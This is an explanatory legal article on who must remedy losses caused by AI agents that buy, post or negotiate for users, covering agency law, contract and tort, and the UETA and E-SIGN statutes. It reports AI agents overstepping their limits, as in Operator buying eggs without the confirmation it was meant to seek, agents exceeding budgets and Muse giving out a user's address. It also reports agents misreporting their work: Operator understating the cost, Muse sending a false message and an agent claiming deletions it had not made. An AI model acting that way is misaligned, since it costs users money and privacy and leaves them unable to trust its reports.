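# Remedies for Harm Done by AI Agents Acting on Someone's Behalf

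## What can go wrong when an AI agent acts for someone, and what can a remedy do?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions for someone, such as ordering, paying or posting, without approval of each step. When one of those actions causes a loss, the law of remedies decides what the injured person can get and from whom. The remedy may be money back, release from a deal, compensation or a correction. In the United States, it is still unsettled who must provide it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to apply existing agency law (the rules on one person acting for another), product liability and negligence law, along with the contracts between the companies involved and the few statutes that assign responsibility.

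An early and well-documented case involved the purchase of a carton of eggs. In January 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released Operator, an agent that used its own web browser, clicking and typing as a person would. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, described his trial of it in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, dates the purchase to February 7, 2025.

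Fowler told Operator to "find the cheapest" dozen eggs available for home delivery and gave it his address. He logged in to his grocery delivery accounts so that it could search, and those accounts also held his saved credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs there to check the final price. It switched to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later his card app alerted him to a $31.43 purchase: $13.19 for the eggs, $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag. Operator reported the order only afterward and gave the total as $19.68.

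OpenAI had a safeguard against this. According to its *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent should ask for approval before finalizing any significant action, such as submitting an order. Operator did not ask Fowler. OpenAI told him that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally" sent no confirmation, and that it had begun to tighten the requirements and improve the detection of ambiguous requests. OpenAI said it had trained the model to ask for confirmation, and trained behavior can lapse in a way that a bank's spending limit cannot. In July 2025 the company merged Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent, which, AARP reports, also asks permission before it buys anything.

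### How many people use agents that can spend

Operator was a preview for Americans on a $200-a-month plan, but its successors reach many more people. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched a personal agent named Muse in the United States and Canada on September 8, 2026. By October 21, more than 10 million people had set one up, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told analysts (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). He said that a quarter of them used it daily, that shopping was the most common use, and that the average purchase was more than $200. A mistake on an average order would therefore cost over six times what Fowler paid for his eggs.

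OpenAI's competing agents, Dots, can browse, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects. On December 2, 2026, the company extended them from its $100 plan to its $20-a-month plan and brought them to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

More adults use AI for shopping than trust it to pay. Just before the holiday sales, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task and 23% trusted it to handle transactions. Agents also seem to make few purchases. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes an estimate from Ndidi Oteh, who runs Accenture Song, the marketing arm of the consultancy Accenture. She says that agents made less than 1% of American purchases on Black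 Friday and Cyber Monday, and that the share could reach 10% next year. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives a far smaller figure of about one Black Friday order in 6,150, or 0.016%. If that figure is more accurate, reaching 10% would require roughly six-hundredfold growth in a year.

So there are probably still few such disputes, and judges have rarely had to rule on them. But products that could lead to many more are already on millions of phones.

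### The people involved

Four parties recur in these disputes. The user is the person or firm the agent acts for, the provider is the company that supplies or runs the agent, and the counterparty is whoever the agent deals with. A bystander is someone the agent harms without ever dealing with them. In the egg case, the user was Fowler, the provider was OpenAI, and the counterparties were Instacart and the store that sold the eggs. There was no bystander.

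A business can also be a user, for instance when it puts an agent on its website to answer customers, who are then the counterparties. Both sides of a sale may soon use agents. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for consumers' agents to deal directly with businesses' agents. The provider can also have a stake in a purchase going through. Meta, for example, plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale.

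An unwanted purchase like Fowler's is the simplest kind of trouble, because the loss is a known sum and falls first on the user.

A broken or mistaken promise is messier, because both sides can end up with a complaint. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's Muse handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace, where he was selling a computer keyboard. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) reports his account that Muse agreed to a low price and gave the buyer his home address. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 in the evening and sent several messages. At 9:27 Robb's account sent an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", which was false. At 9:38 the buyer gave up, and he left Robb a bad rating. David Singleton of the Muse team said that when Meta had looked into similar reports in the past,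 it had consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer was already there. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the two men eventually made amends. Had they not, the buyer could have complained of a wasted trip and a deal that nobody honored, and Robb of a price he never chose, a stranger who knew where he lived, and a bad rating.

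The third kind of trouble is a defamatory post, a false statement of fact, published to others, that damages someone's reputation. Suppose a roofing company lets an agent run its social media account, and the agent falsely posts that a rival roofer in the same town was convicted of fraud. The rival never used the agent, bought anything through it or agreed to anyone's terms, but he may lose more than Fowler and Robb combined.

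### Contract and tort

Which remedies are open to these people depends first on whether their claim lies in contract or in tort.

Contract law enforces duties that people agreed to take on. It normally binds only those who made the agreement. Damages usually aim to put the disappointed party where they would have been if the contract had been performed. Suppose Muse had sold Robb's keyboard for $40, and the buyer then had to pay $70 for the same model elsewhere. If the deal bound Robb, the buyer's loss in contract would be $30, the value of the bargain.

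Tort law covers wrongs that do not depend on any agreement, such as defamation or carelessness that injures someone. Tort damages are meant to put the victim back where they stood before the wrong. A buyer who sued over the false message that Robb was at home would seek the cost of the trip and compensation for the lost evening, and the price of keyboards would not affect the amount.

The same event can support both sorts of claim, and the choice between them matters. The roofer has no contract with anybody and can sue only in tort. Fowler's loss, by contrast, was purely financial, and American courts are generally reluctant to compensate such losses in negligence suits, so his more natural claim against OpenAI would rest on their contract. OpenAI wrote that contract, and providers commonly use their contracts to disclaim responsibility for dealings between user and merchant. However, the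 Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* raises the possibility that courts would refuse to enforce a clause that puts the entire risk on the user.

### What each remedy does

Cancelling a deal means that the buyer returns the goods, the seller returns the price, and the law treats the parties as if they had never agreed. Lawyers call this avoiding the contract, and it requires a defect, such as certain kinds of mistake. The missing confirmation in Fowler's case matters here because of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted. Under the Act, an individual may be able to avoid a transaction made through software that gave no chance to prevent or correct an error. Cancelling takes little effort, since it can begin with a message to the shop. It works better for goods that can be sent back than for groceries, and it doesn't help the roofer,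 who has no deal to cancel.

A customer can also ask for the payment to be reversed by their bank or card issuer, which may return the money and recover it from the merchant's side. This does not by itself decide whether there was a valid sale, and a merchant who thinks there was can still pursue the customer for the price. Whether the payment is reversed depends partly on how the bank classifies the purchase. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity-verification company Nametag, says that banks treat a purchase by an agent the customer authorized as the customer's responsibility. That is one vendor's reading, and it does not cover all of payment law.

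Damages are money that a court orders a defendant to pay for a loss. They are the most flexible remedy, because they can cover losses that a refund cannot, such as customers the roofer lost because of the post. They are also slow, because the claimant has to identify a defendant, prove the loss and its cause, win, and then collect. Hardly anyone would do this for $31.43, even in a small-claims court. When many people each lose a small amount, they may have a right to damages that almost none of them use.

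Some victims want something other than money. The roofer wants the post taken down and a correction published, and Robb presumably wanted his address back. A court can order a defendant to do something or stop doing it by issuing an injunction. In March 2026 a federal court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order made before trial, against the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, had been logging in to customers' Amazon accounts at their request and buying things there. The judge found that Amazon would probably win under computer-misuse laws, because Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The case has since gone to the federal appeals court. The order bound the provider, which is necessary for any order about an agent's future conduct to change the software. Courts are more cautious about speech. American judges seldom order anyone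 to take down a statement before a ruling that it is false, and by then most of the post's readers have already seen it.

A regulator's refund order can cover many customers at once. A public body such as the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general brings a case against a company, and the company repays the customers it harmed. The customers don't need a lawyer, but they have no control over the process. The agency chooses its cases and will tend to prefer a pattern of thousands of bad orders to one bad order for a carton of eggs. Public enforcers have begun to take an interest in AI companies. Florida's attorney general, for example, has sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT is addictive and unreliable without meaningful safeguards, though that suit concerns the chatbot and not purchases.

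### Why nobody can sue the agent itself

After the failed pickup, Muse sent Robb a summary that said the false reply to the buyer was "on me". The phrase has no legal effect. To be a defendant, an entity needs legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Corporations have it because statutes grant it, and they also have assets, a registered address and officers who can be compelled to appear in court. No comparable statute covers software in the United States, and Frankfurt Kurnit thinks it unlikely that courts will, on their own initiative, treat agents as legal persons.

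A legislature could in principle create the status, but it would do little for the victim because an agent owns nothing. Muse spends the user's money through the user's account, so a judgment that somehow reached the agent's funds would be collected from the user. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if they cannot pay what a court would award, and an AI agent is judgment-proof unless someone provides money to cover judgments against it.

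The people behind an agent have an incentive to blame it for harm. An airline tried this in Canada after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable for the information on its own website. California has since barred a similar defense. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A plaintiff must still establish that the particular user or provider is legally responsible for what the software did.

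## Does agency law bind the user to deals the AI agent makes?

If the buyer of Robb's keyboard had sued to get it at the agreed price, the court would first have had to decide whether Muse could commit Robb to a sale. Agency law governs that question when the go-between is human. American judges made most of this law, state by state. Lawyers usually start with the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of those rulings that courts often follow but don't have to.

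Section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a fiduciary relationship between two persons. One, the principal, "manifests assent" that the other, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. "Fiduciary" means that the agent must put the principal's interests before its own.

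*Agency Law in Cyberspace*, by Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, shows how much agency depends on control. In Batzel v. Smith (2003), a company had paid $8,000 to sponsor a website and presumably hoped to gain from it. But the sponsorship agreement gave the company no right to control what the site's operator published, so the judges held that the operator was not its agent. Someone who gives an AI agent instructions and can stop it at any time meets the control part of the definition more easily.

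Suppose a user tells an AI agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one for $28 and buys it anyway, using the user's account at a shop and the card saved there. Assume for now that the software legally counts as an agent.

### Did the agent have authority to buy?

An agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct toward it that the principal wants it to act that way. An instruction not to buy rules out that belief, so the agent had no actual authority to buy the shirt.

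Most instructions leave the agent more room. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. It must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and the boss gets on the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, when UPS would have cost $100 and the Postal Service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to do that, because the task was urgent and the boss gave no further direction. Lawyers call this implied authority, which is part of actual authority. Similarly, an AI agent told only to get a shirt under $30 could probably pay $6 for shipping on a $28 shirt, although the user might reply that the limit meant the total.

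The test depends on what the agent reasonably believed, which is an awkward standard for software. A court could instead ask what a reasonable person would have understood by the instruction. The answer is clear for the shirt but harder to reach when the user's goal is vague. *Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for liability when agents cause harm, describes a user who wanted speaking access and meetings at Davos and whose agent agreed to pay for a sponsorship. Under the framework, a general request like that should not authorize a five-figure commitment. The user's liability depends on whether they controlled or knowingly approved the means, and a user who had granted blanket authority to pay could have to bear part of the loss.

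For apparent authority to exist, the shop must reasonably believe that the agent has authority, and that belief must be traceable to something the principal, here the user, said or did. The agent's own assurances don't count, however convincing. Desai and Riedl point out that without this doctrine, a principal could keep the profitable deals and disown the rest, and nobody could safely deal with an agent.

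DeMott uses two cases to show how far the doctrine reaches. In CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express (2006), Albert Arillotta emailed a railroad to buy old railcars for scrap, using an address at recoveryexpress.com. Recovery Express had given him the address because its officers had an interest in his firm, which shared Recovery Express's office. He took the cars apart and hauled them away, and his check for $115,757.36 bounced. The railroad sued Recovery Express and lost. The court reasoned that a company email address shows some connection with the company but no authority to buy railcars, because otherwise a night watchman with a company address could sign the same contracts as the president.

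The singers in Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc. (1917) did better. Edison's record company sent an agent to hire them for recitals that compared their live voices with its recordings. The company had authorized him to offer only fees that depended on each recital's revenue, but he promised that they would be paid regardless. The court held the company to his promise because such a restriction was unheard of for recitals and the singers had no reason to suspect it.

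The shirt purchase looks more like Kidd. The user gave the agent an account with a saved card and a delivery address, which is what a buyer normally needs to order from a shop. But the shop probably didn't know that software placed the order, so it held no belief about an agent's authority. The nearest rule is section 2.06 of the Restatement, on undisclosed principals, whose existence the counterparty doesn't know about. An undisclosed principal cannot rely on private instructions that cut the agent's authority below what a counterparty would reasonably expect. The fit is imperfect, since the shop knew about the user but not the agent. Still, it is hard to see why users who hide their agents should be treated better than undisclosed principals.

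If the agent identifies itself, the shop can learn of the limit too. The Future of Privacy Forum points to protocols that can tell merchants how far an agent's authority extends. A shop that receives an order marked "search only" can't reasonably believe that the user authorized a purchase. Under Australian law, too, internal limits on authority are irrelevant unless the principal has communicated them to the other side, according to the law firm Thomson Geer's *Agency reimagined* (2026).

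DeMott's *Ratification* notes that a principal's pattern of letting earlier transactions stand may create actual or apparent authority for similar ones later. A user who accepts two shirts the agent bought without being asked may find it harder to reject a third.

Estoppel covers cases in which the user gave the shop no sign that the agent had authority, such as when the agent opens a new account in the user's name. Under section 2.05, the user may still be liable if they intentionally or carelessly caused the shop to believe that the order was on their account, or if they knew of the belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it. The shop must also have changed its position for the worse because of the belief, for instance by packing and mailing the shirt. The shop has a decent argument if the user gets a card alert, as Fowler did, but ignores it and lets the goods ship, and a very weak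 one if the user cancels at once.

### Keeping the shirt

Even if the deal does not bind the user, the user can ratify it, which means adopting it afterward. Under the definition in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency*, a person who affirms an earlier act gives it the same effect as if the agent had had actual authority. According to *Breach of Warranty of Authority*, by the legal blogger Ham, the user can ratify by saying so or by behaving in a way that reasonably implies consent. Louisiana's civil code includes the second method. Under the Louisiana State Legislature's *Art. 1843. Ratification* (1984), a person who knows of the obligation and accepts its benefit has tacitly ratified it. Under that rule, a user who knows that the agent bought a shirt and then wears it has ratified the purchase.

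Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western states, ratification requires a conscious decision to approve the act with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". This could matter a good deal with AI agents, because their reports are sometimes wrong. Operator understated what Fowler's eggs had cost, so a user who relied on its report and kept them would not have known a material fact.

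Accepting money from a third party doesn't necessarily ratify the deal either. In Siener v. Zeff (2008), a lawyer settled his client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the check and disappeared. The client recovered the same sum from the state bar's client protection fund, and the insurer argued that this ratified the settlement. The Colorado court refused to treat it as clear ratification without more facts. By the same logic, a user who takes a goodwill credit from the provider has probably not ratified the purchase.

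A user who knows all the facts does not ratify a deal just by staying silent, unless past dealings gave the shop reason to take silence as consent. Nor can a user ratify only part of a deal if that would disadvantage the shop. A user who keeps the shirt must also pay for shipping and is responsible for how the agent got the deal. For example, if the agent got a discount by falsely telling the shop that the user was a student, a user who ratifies the purchase becomes responsible for that lie.

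DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option, because the principal can see how the market has moved before choosing. An AI agent could easily create many such options. For example, it could place fifty unauthorized orders for concert tickets, and its user could wait to see which shows sold out. American law limits this by letting the seller withdraw before the user ratifies, which English law does not allow. In Germany, a seller can demand an answer, and the principal loses the power to ratify after two weeks without one. These rules don't help a seller who doesn't know that an order was unauthorized, which is one more reason for courts to hold users to orders that come through their own accounts.

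### Agent or instrument?

All of this assumes that software can be an agent, but under the Restatement it cannot. Section 3.05 allows any "person" to act as an agent, and comment e to section 1.04 treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. DeMott explains that a program cannot hold rights or owe obligations, so agency law classes it with typewriters, calculators and fax machines. If it malfunctions, even in ways that neither its designer nor its user expected, the consequences for the user are the same as for any other faulty machine. DeMott rejects the comparison with an employee who goes off on a "frolic" of his own, for whose torts the employer is not liable.

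The textbook writer Kleinberger (2011) states that a machine or program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The official comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also describe such software as a tool. *Artificial acceptance*, by the British law firm Cripps, takes the same position under English law and concludes that users will be bound by the terms their software accepts if the terms are lawful and the vendor took reasonable steps to disclose them.

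If the law does not treat the software as an agent, the user cannot argue that it exceeded its authority. The order for the shirt is the user's own, as if the user had clicked the button, and the instruction not to buy does not affect the seller. The user has only the defenses available to anyone who clicks the wrong button, such as mistake.

| What the shop received | If the software is a legal agent | If the software is an instrument |
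|---|---|---|
| An ordinary order from the user's account | The deal probably binds the user, because a private limit does not count against the shop | The deal binds the user |
| An order marked "search only" | The deal does not bind the user without ratification | The order is still the user's, but the user can argue that the shop knew it was a mistake |
| An order from a new account that the agent opened in the user's name, which the user cancelled at once | The deal probably does not bind the user | The deal binds the user unless a defense such as mistake applies |

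So the dispute makes no difference in the most common case. It matters when the shop had warning, or when the user did nothing to make the order look genuine.

Litigants describe software's legal status in whichever way helps their case. *Agentic commerce*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, contrasts the Air Canada case with one from Singapore, in which a cryptocurrency platform called Quoine cancelled trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted the court to treat the programs as legal agents, so that the users would be treated as knowing what a human trader would have noticed about the price. Air Canada had called its chatbot a separate entity to avoid paying. Both companies lost. The Singapore judges relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning that they did exactly what their programmers had written. That description is harder to apply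 to an AI agent that buys a shirt after being told not to.

The instrument view also dates from a time when programs did less. In about 2006, DeMott was describing programs that transact "within constraints identified" in their code. An AI agent chooses how to reach a goal, and it can break a constraint that its user typed in plain English. But DeMott's reason for the rule was that programs lack legal personality, which is also true of Muse. Until a legislature or a high court changes this, the instrument view is the safer prediction of what an American judge would do.

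### The missing defendant

If a human assistant had bought the shirt, someone would be liable for the mistake whether or not the assistant had authority to buy it.

If an unauthorized deal binds the user, the assistant has broken the duty in section 8.09 to act only within actual authority, and owes the user for the loss. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who has a $100 limit for sending a document overnight and spends $150. If the extra spending was unauthorized, the agent has to pay the $50 difference.

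If the deal does not bind the user, the shop has the claim instead. Under section 6.10, a person who purports to make a contract for someone else implicitly promises the counterparty that they have the power to do so. This promise, called the warranty of authority, goes back to the English case Collen v Wright (1857), in which a land agent signed a farm lease for an owner who had not authorized it. The agent had to compensate the other side whether or not he had been careless.

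An honest mistake is no defense today either. Ham writes in *Agent Liability to Third Party* that the claim is separate from the contract and that the counterparty need not prove reliance. Damages can include what the shop expected to gain from the sale. The agent is not liable if it gives notice that it does not warrant its authority, or if the principal ratifies the contract. Singapore has the same basic rule, according to Singapore Law Watch, a legal information site. A human agent who never mentions a principal is a party to the contract, so the shop can sue the agent for the price.

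Neither claim is worth anything against an AI agent, because it has no money to pay a judgment. If the deal binds the user, the user loses $28 and has an unwanted shirt. If it does not, the shop loses the sale and perhaps the postage. The rules on authority therefore decide who bears the loss, whereas with human agents they mostly decide who has to pursue the agent.

Human agents can also be unable to pay a judgment. After the railroad lost to Recovery Express, it was left with the buyer, Arillotta, whose check had bounced and whose firm no longer existed. But Arillotta could have been solvent. Many human agents have wages, savings or an employer, and knowing that they may have to pay gives them a reason to check that a purchase is authorized before making it.

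The obvious substitute is the provider, which has money and controls how the agent behaves, but agency law has no settled role for it. Christina Lee, one of the scholars in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, calls developers "shadow principals" because they influence the agent without fitting any existing category.

### Should courts apply agency law anyway?

Some writers would apply the doctrine directly to software. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues that treating sophisticated programs as legal agents would protect both their users and the people who deal with them, because courts could draw on a large body of settled law. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, in the Syracuse Journal of Science & Technology Law, applies the doctrine to a customer-service chatbot that gave a shopper an invalid discount code. Its test is what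 the business led customers to believe the chatbot could do, and the chatbot's scripts are relevant only to actual authority.

One objection to applying agency law is that an agent must be a person. Lauren Scholz, whose work Gilbert + Tobin discuss, answers it by calling algorithms "constructive agents". Courts would use agency law to work out what the companies behind the algorithms owe, without treating the algorithms as people. Oliver thinks this is needlessly complicated. In his view, anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts has made an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program proposes. Courts would then never have to decide what a program believed or intended, as they otherwise would whenever someone pleaded mistake or bad faith.

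Oliver's route is simpler but hard on users. The user who asked for a shirt under $30 and asked the agent not to buy it would seem to have offered to pay whatever the agent agreed to. Scholz's approach allows the argument that the shop should have known better, which makes it more attractive, provided shops can see the limits on the agent.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues reject the analogy between AI agents and human agents in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but the model's trainer, the company that hosts it, the application developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does. The user cannot see most of that influence. They also argue that an AI agent cannot perform the duties a human agent owes, which include loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience.

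The duty of loyalty fails when a provider builds its own interests into the agent. In a test of 23 language models, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. The duty of disclosure fails because an agent can't reliably report what it has done. In one reported case, an agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names, but they were still in the working text of its session. In a reported failure of care, an agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email.

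The shirt purchase breaks the duty of obedience, which AI agents have often failed to meet. Gilbert + Tobin report a study in which shopping agents looked for the best price on a phone. The agents paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget about 10% of the time, and closer to 20% when the budget was mid-range. They also routinely revealed the budget after being told to keep it private, which a human negotiator would consider a basic mistake.

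Some of this evidence comes from models that companies have since replaced, and current ones may well obey better. But the strongest argument against treating AI agents as legal agents does not depend on error rates. Fiduciary duties work on people because people can lose money, reputation and freedom. Software has none of these to lose, so the threat of liability cannot make it more careful. Kolt (2026) likewise doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on AI agents as they do on people. Cheong and colleagues would spread responsibility among the companies that build and run the agent, and require records showing which companies shaped its actions.

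Desai and Riedl also think it is a mistake to equate software with a human agent, but they find more use for agency law. They treat it as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, with the rules on authority becoming limits on what the software can do and the duty of loyalty becoming a training goal. Their 2025 paper describes an AI agent that finds the same item at $425 and $450 and chooses the higher price because its provider has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did that would breach the duty of loyalty, and Desai and Riedl want developers to train software not to do it. They also want the AI agent to explain its plan before acting, so that the user can stop any purchase in it.

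They worry less than many lawyers do about agents running out of control in online shops, because a purchase needs the seller's cooperation. Software normally buys through an API, an interface that accepts only the requests its owner allows, so a store can refuse an order that falls outside its rules. They also point to card companies and marketplaces, which already resolve many disputes between strangers faster than a court would.

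This works well where agents use such interfaces, but many do not. Operator and Comet both shopped through customers' ordinary accounts, and a shop that cannot tell an agent from a person cannot apply special rules to the agent. A specification also sets out what engineers should prevent, but not who pays when prevention fails. Desai and Riedl leave that largely to the payment system and the platforms, which may be enough for a shirt but probably not for a five-figure sponsorship.

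A bill in Congress would adopt part of their idea. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in the summer of 2026, would require consumer agents to work under documented, limited and revocable authorization from the user, and to keep records of what they do. The Regulatory Review's summary does not mention a duty to show the authorization to shops. Such a duty would matter because, under section 3.11 of the Restatement, apparent authority can outlast actual authority. A user might withdraw an agent's permission in an app on Monday and still have to pay for what it buys on Tuesday, if the shop had good reason to think the agent still had permission.

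## What do the electronic-contract statutes say about deals made by software?

Judges developed agency law around human go-betweens. Legislatures have also written rules for contracts that software makes, most of them around 2000, when the software was a bookseller's website or a factory computer that reordered parts.

The most widely adopted electronic-contract statute is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA. It comes from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a group of lawyers whom the states appoint to draft laws for all of them to adopt. New York is the only state that has not adopted UETA, according to the law firm Proskauer.

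Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), courts may not refuse to enforce a contract just because it is electronic. The drafters warned that UETA is not a general contract statute, and they left most disputes over mistakes and terms to existing law. UETA covers a sale only if both sides agreed to deal electronically. A court can infer that agreement from their conduct, so a user who connects an AI agent to a shopping account would struggle to deny having agreed.

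### The agent as a tool

Section 2 of UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, wholly or partly without a person reviewing it or stepping in. An AI agent that places an order without asking easily fits this definition. If the agent first asks and the user approves the order, the user has reviewed it, and the case differs little from clicking a "buy" button.

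Section 14 removes the objection that nobody made the contract. Two electronic agents can form one even if no individual knew what they were doing or saw the terms, and an electronic agent and a person can also form one. The drafters explained that the required intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. Proskauer sees a difficulty with this because the company that programs an AI agent and the person who uses it may want different things, as when the agent favors a shop that has a deal with its provider. Proskauer doubts that this alone would move liability from the user to the provider, but it expects harder cases if their aims diverge further.

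Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters' comment extends this to the acts of the person's human and electronic agents, such as a computer programmed to send a purchase order when stock runs low. The shop can use any evidence to prove that the order was the user's act, including a password or other security procedure, and the user can respond with evidence of forgery or fraud.

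Even when an order is attributed to a person, its effect under section 9(b) depends on the circumstances, the parties' agreement and other law, which leaves room for the defense of mistake.

The drafters regarded such software as a tool. They wrote in a comment on the definition that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results, because the tool has "no independent volition of its own". But they also thought that programs might one day learn from experience and devise new instructions for themselves, and that courts could then interpret the definition "accordingly".

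They did not say what that would mean. A court could decide that an agent like Muse is too advanced to fit the definition and apply the rules on authority, so that the user's limits would count. It could equally decide that Muse is still an electronic agent, only a more capable one, and hold the user to its deals. The comment is also only guidance, since legislatures enact the text of a uniform law and judges use the comments to interpret it. A lawyer for the user can cite it but would need much more to win.

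Some scholars disliked the tool approach from the start. In *Spirits in a Material World*, Kerr (1999) noted that UETA and similar proposals all treated programs as extensions of the people and companies using them, although newer software could start and finish a deal without anyone knowing. He argued for an approach based on agency law, including its rules on authority and ratification. The legislatures chose attribution, which is simpler for sellers because they don't have to ask what instructions a program had.

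### The federal condition

The federal E-SIGN Act covers electronic contracts in interstate commerce and generally gives way to UETA in states that have adopted it. Under its rule on electronic agents, which Proskauer quotes, a contract may not be denied legal effect solely because electronic agents helped to make it, provided that their actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

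E-SIGN does not explain when an action is legally attributable. The drafters' comment to UETA says that the act of the tool is the act of its user, but a court applying E-SIGN would have to look to the contracts involved and to general contract law. This matters most in New York, whose electronic-signature statute doesn't mention electronic agents. Proskauer suggests that a New York court might apply E-SIGN or look to UETA and its comments. So a New York user whose agent ignored an instruction has slightly more room to argue than one in New Jersey, though both will probably lose if the order looked normal to the shop.

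### Does section 10 let users cancel an agent's mistakes?

Section 10 of UETA, which deals with errors, may be the most misunderstood rule in this area. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, a post for Stanford Law School, write that it lets customers reverse a purchase if their AI agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error, and that no contract term can take this right away. The Future of Privacy Forum takes the same view. Proskauer says only that section 10 "may be relevant" to an agent's misunderstandings. One of Proskauer's examples is a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food and gets 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians.

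If Stern and Greenwood are right, an agent's user has a strong remedy against the shop. But section 10(2) applies to a mistake an individual makes while dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". The individual can cancel if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. They must also promptly tell the other person about it, take reasonable steps to return the goods (or destroy them if told to), and not have used or benefited from them.

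On the narrow reading, the individual is the shopper, the other person is the shop, and the electronic agent is the shop's website. The rule protects someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a site that takes the order at once. It doesn't protect the dog owner, whose request would have been clear to a human and whose own software got it wrong. The drafters' comment supports this reading, because it limits section 10(2) to human error in dealing with the other party's electronic agent. It calls an error by the electronic agent a "system error", which falls under the other parts of section 10.

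There are two ways to argue for the broad reading. The first treats the provider as the "other person". Operator was OpenAI's program, so if Geoffrey Fowler's instruction about the eggs was unclear, he arguably made an error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, which gave him no chance to correct it. But section 10 concerns records that pass between the parties to a transaction, and OpenAI did not sell him the eggs. It would make little sense for him to return them to OpenAI, and the section gives no reason for a grocer to refund him because OpenAI's software failed to ask.

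This argument is stronger when the software also works for the seller. The Future of Privacy Forum describes Amazon's "Buy For Me" feature, which lets customers buy other merchants' goods on Amazon's site by sending those merchants the customers' payment and shipping details. A customer who made a mistake there could plausibly argue that the program belonged to the selling side.

The other argument starts from section 9. If the agent's acts are the user's acts, then perhaps its mistakes are the user's too, just as a typing error is the typist's even when a sticky key caused it. The user would then have made an error in dealing with the shop's website. It seems unfair to treat the software as part of the user when it places an order but as separate when it makes a mistake. However, the comment limits the right to cancel to human errors. The argument would also rarely help in practice, because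 many shops show a confirmation screen before payment, and the drafters considered that enough to defeat the right. An AI agent may click past the screen in a second, but the shop has still provided the opportunity to correct the error.

The narrow reading is better. The drafters wanted to encourage anyone who deals through an electronic agent to build in safeguards for the individuals on the other side. The broad reading would often punish a shop for a missing safeguard in software it neither chose nor controls. Stern and Greenwood themselves say the practical effect of these provisions is largely untested, and users should not count on a court adopting their reading. Their advice to providers is sound either way, because a confirmation step prevents mistakes and makes it much harder for a user to disown an order.

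Canadian law is similar. Under section 21 of Ontario's *Electronic Commerce Act, 2000*, if an individual makes a material error while dealing with "another person's electronic agent" and has no chance to fix it, "the other person" may be unable to enforce the deal. "The other person" must mean the individual's counterparty, since that is who would enforce the deal. When Muse sold Matt Robb's keyboard in Toronto, section 21 could have protected the buyer if he had typed the wrong price into the chat, but it did not protect Robb from what his own agent typed.

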